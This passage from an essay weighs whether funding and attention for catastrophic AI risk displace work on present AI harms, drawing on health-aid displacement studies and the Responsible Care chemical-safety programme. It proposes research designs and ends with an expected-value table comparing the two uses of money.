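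1. Record where the new money came from, and obtain the funder's ranking of the proposals it rejected. The ones that just missed out are the best guide to what it would otherwise have funded.
2. Find out where each new employee worked before and what they worked on.
3. Use time records and interviews to see whether the old employer replaced them, and which work stopped in the meantime.
4. Check whether another organisation took over that work.

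Suppose companies hire 60 evaluators, 12 of whom had been checking software for bias at regulators and charities. The regulators and charities replace seven of the 12 with equally skilled people from advertising firms. Work on bias has lost five people, so the displacement rate in staff is 5/60, or about 0.08. If the seven replacements had instead left bias work at other regulators, and their old jobs had stayed empty, the loss would be 12 and the rate 0.2. Researchers therefore have to follow the chain of vacancies to its end.

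Health economists have already estimated how much one source of funding displaces another. Spending on HIV in poor countries grew so fast that it caused a dispute much like the one about AI. According to *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia*, some people said it took money from general health care, while others said it strengthened health systems. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (2010) estimated that governments cut their own health spending by $0.43 to $1.14 for each extra dollar of health aid they received. Aid to non-governmental organisations was associated with higher government spending. *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013) gave a central estimate of $0.46 for the cut per dollar of aid to governments, with a 95% interval of $0.24 to $0.67.

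But these estimates compare countries, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. The development think tank CGD pointed out that governments that spend little on health may attract more aid, or something else may affect both. Comparisons of AI policy have the same problem, since a country might set up an institute for advanced AI because its ordinary regulators are weak.

A small statistical error can also reverse the answer. One reanalysis of the aid data concluded that a few unusual countries and doubtful figures had strongly influenced the result. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) withdrew that reanalysis in *Retraction* after discovering that they had left out an adjustment for lasting differences between countries. With the adjustment, their results were similar to those of the original study. People on both sides of the AI dispute should therefore agree on the method before anyone sees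 the data.

Growth in total funding can hide displacement too. *‘Show me the money’*, an analysis of American health aid from 1995 to 2019, found that money for HIV looked additional because total aid had also risen. But the shares for health systems and reproductive health fell, and the analysis could not establish whether they would have received more without the HIV funding. A tracing study could answer that question better if funders kept honest records of what they turned down. Many will not, and a foundation that cares about its reputation has good reason to say that its new programme took no money from existing ones.

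Murray and colleagues add that displacement may not reverse when the money stops. If donors lost interest in AI catastrophe in 2030, regulators might not get their engineers back, so the study should run both while funding grows and after it falls.

### Safeguards built for a catastrophe

If the two concerns support each other, organisations that adopt safeguards because they fear a catastrophe should also have fewer ordinary failures. The chemical industry provides a precedent. After the Bhopal disaster killed about 20,000 people in India, the industry created a programme called Responsible Care. Chief executives of member companies sign annual safety reports and answer to their peers at regular meetings, and their plants audit themselves.

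In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) followed 2,963 American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose companies belonged to an industry self-regulation program had 1.59 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, according to the slides for *Does industry self‐regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. Companies with more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join. After correcting for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction.

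That estimate is fragile. It implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at other plants, and it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that the programme prevented 0.66 accidents. Both methods suggest some benefit for everyday safety, but its size depends heavily on how researchers choose the comparison.

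Members also promised to reduce pollution but did not. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think that managers could prevent accidents at fairly low cost by being attentive, while cutting pollution required expensive equipment and brought little reward. Similarly, fear of catastrophe might lead staff at an AI company to read their logs sooner but not lead the company to pay for better training data on minorities.

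Outside checks may also help less than their supporters hope. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents after Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. This is a reason not to assume that audits of AI companies will reduce ordinary harm.

A follow-up of AI companies would work like this:

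1. List companies that adopted a particular safeguard, such as outside evaluators or constant monitoring of agents, and the date on which each began. Find similar companies that had not yet done so.
2. Decide in advance which ordinary failures to count, such as privacy leaks, biased decisions and false messages to outsiders.
3. Count them for two years before and after, per million tasks, because a company whose customers double will probably have more failures.
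4. Record how long each failure lasted before somebody corrected it.

Better monitoring makes raw counts of reported failures misleading. Suppose a company has 100 failures a year and notices and reports 20 of them. A new safeguard cuts failures to 50, but better monitoring lets staff notice 60% of them, so the company reports 30. Reported failures have risen by 50% even though actual failures have halved. A surge of interest in AI has a similar effect because more journalists and customers look for mistakes.

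Researchers therefore need a count that does not depend on how closely a company monitors itself. Independent testers could give every company's models the same set of loan applications, benefit claims and web forms each quarter. The testers would have to keep changing the examples, or companies would train their models to pass the tests. The testers would also need to compare companies that adopted the safeguard at different times, because companies that volunteer early may have been more careful to begin with.

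### Is the quarrel really about distraction?

An analyst who studied web searches and funding in 2023 came to doubt that the question of distraction was important. On this view, the real disagreement is about how large the risks are. Critics dismiss extinction because they think the danger is unreal or unknowable, not because it lies in the future. People who fear extinction care about it because everyone could die, whenever that might happen.

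If someone proved that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everybody within a few decades, nearly everyone would make preventing it a priority, and if someone proved that the chance was minuscule, hardly anyone would want to spend money on preventing it. Agreement about the risks would therefore end the argument about distraction, which may otherwise go on forever.

This is probably true of the most vocal people, but many funders and ministers take both dangers seriously. A minister who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% still needs to know whether a new institute will hire away the equality regulator's only engineers. Müller and Spielkamp would still object even if both sides agreed on the probability, because they also argue from basic rights.

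Another writer who fears extinction has argued that the complaint about "distraction" is a fight over group status. Nobody complains that talking about police incompetence distracts from police corruption, although newspapers have limited space for both. The same people usually complain about both problems, so taking them seriously on one helps them with the other. In AI, the best-known people raising each concern belong to rival groups. Acting on extinction risk suggests that Eliezer Yudkowsky was right and Timnit Gebru was wrong, and the public may then trust Yudkowsky's side more, and Gebru's less, on everything else.

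One reader made the good point in reply that, to someone who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy, a better comparison is between police corruption and police officers possessed by demons. A reformer who had to keep answering questions about demons would call them a distraction without envying anyone's status. The writer answered that people are gentler with allies, so a reformer who saw the demon-hunters as friends would praise them for noticing that something was wrong with the police, then direct their attention to corruption.

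Researchers could test the status explanation by showing people the same proposal for outside inspections, attributed to different sources. If critics supported it when it came from Gebru's institute but opposed it when it came from Anthropic, the result would fit the status explanation, but it would also fit reasonable distrust of a company that wants to shape its own rules. A third version, attributed to an academic who fears extinction and has no stake in any company, would help distinguish the two explanations.

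Even if the quarrel is about status, one side can still displace the other. A legislative committee can hear only a limited number of witnesses. If people who fear extinction gain respect and take four seats that would otherwise have gone to campaigners against bias, those campaigners lose influence over the law.

### When displacement is worth it

None of the four studies could show that displacement was a mistake. Batniji and Bendavid (2013) make the same point about health aid in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*. They argue that displacement should be judged by where the money ends up, since a water chlorination plant is very different from new cars for the cabinet. They cite one analysis in which aid that stayed in its intended sector did no more good than aid governments moved elsewhere.

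Suppose that donors add $50 million to work on catastrophic AI risk and, as a result, safety inspections of ordinary medical software lose $15 million. The displacement rate is 0.3. The catastrophe in question would kill a billion people, and the extra work removes a small share of the chance that it happens. The number of lives the work saves on average is

chance of catastrophe × share of that chance removed × 1 billion.

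| Chance of catastrophe | Share of it removed by the $50m | Lives saved on average | Lives lost for want of the $15m | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 | +700 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 300 | −200 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 300 | −200 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 30 | +70 |

The same amount of money moves from inspections to research in every row. The move is worthwhile in the first row but a mistake in the second, where catastrophe is ten times less likely. It is also a mistake in the third, where catastrophe is as likely as in the first but the extra research achieves little. In the last row, catastrophe is unlikely, but the inspections were doing little good, so moving the money still saves lives. If the first row's other figures stay the same, the move breaks even at a 3% chance of catastrophe.

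The table also leaves out what the other $35 million would otherwise have funded. If it would have saved 800 people from malaria, the first row changes from a gain of 700 lives to a loss of 100, although the displacement rate is still 0.3. Money can therefore be seriously misallocated even if work on present AI harm loses very little.

A donor who believes the first row does not have to accept the 300 deaths, because another $15 million would fund the inspections again, provided that the inspectors have not all moved to jobs in catastrophic risk.
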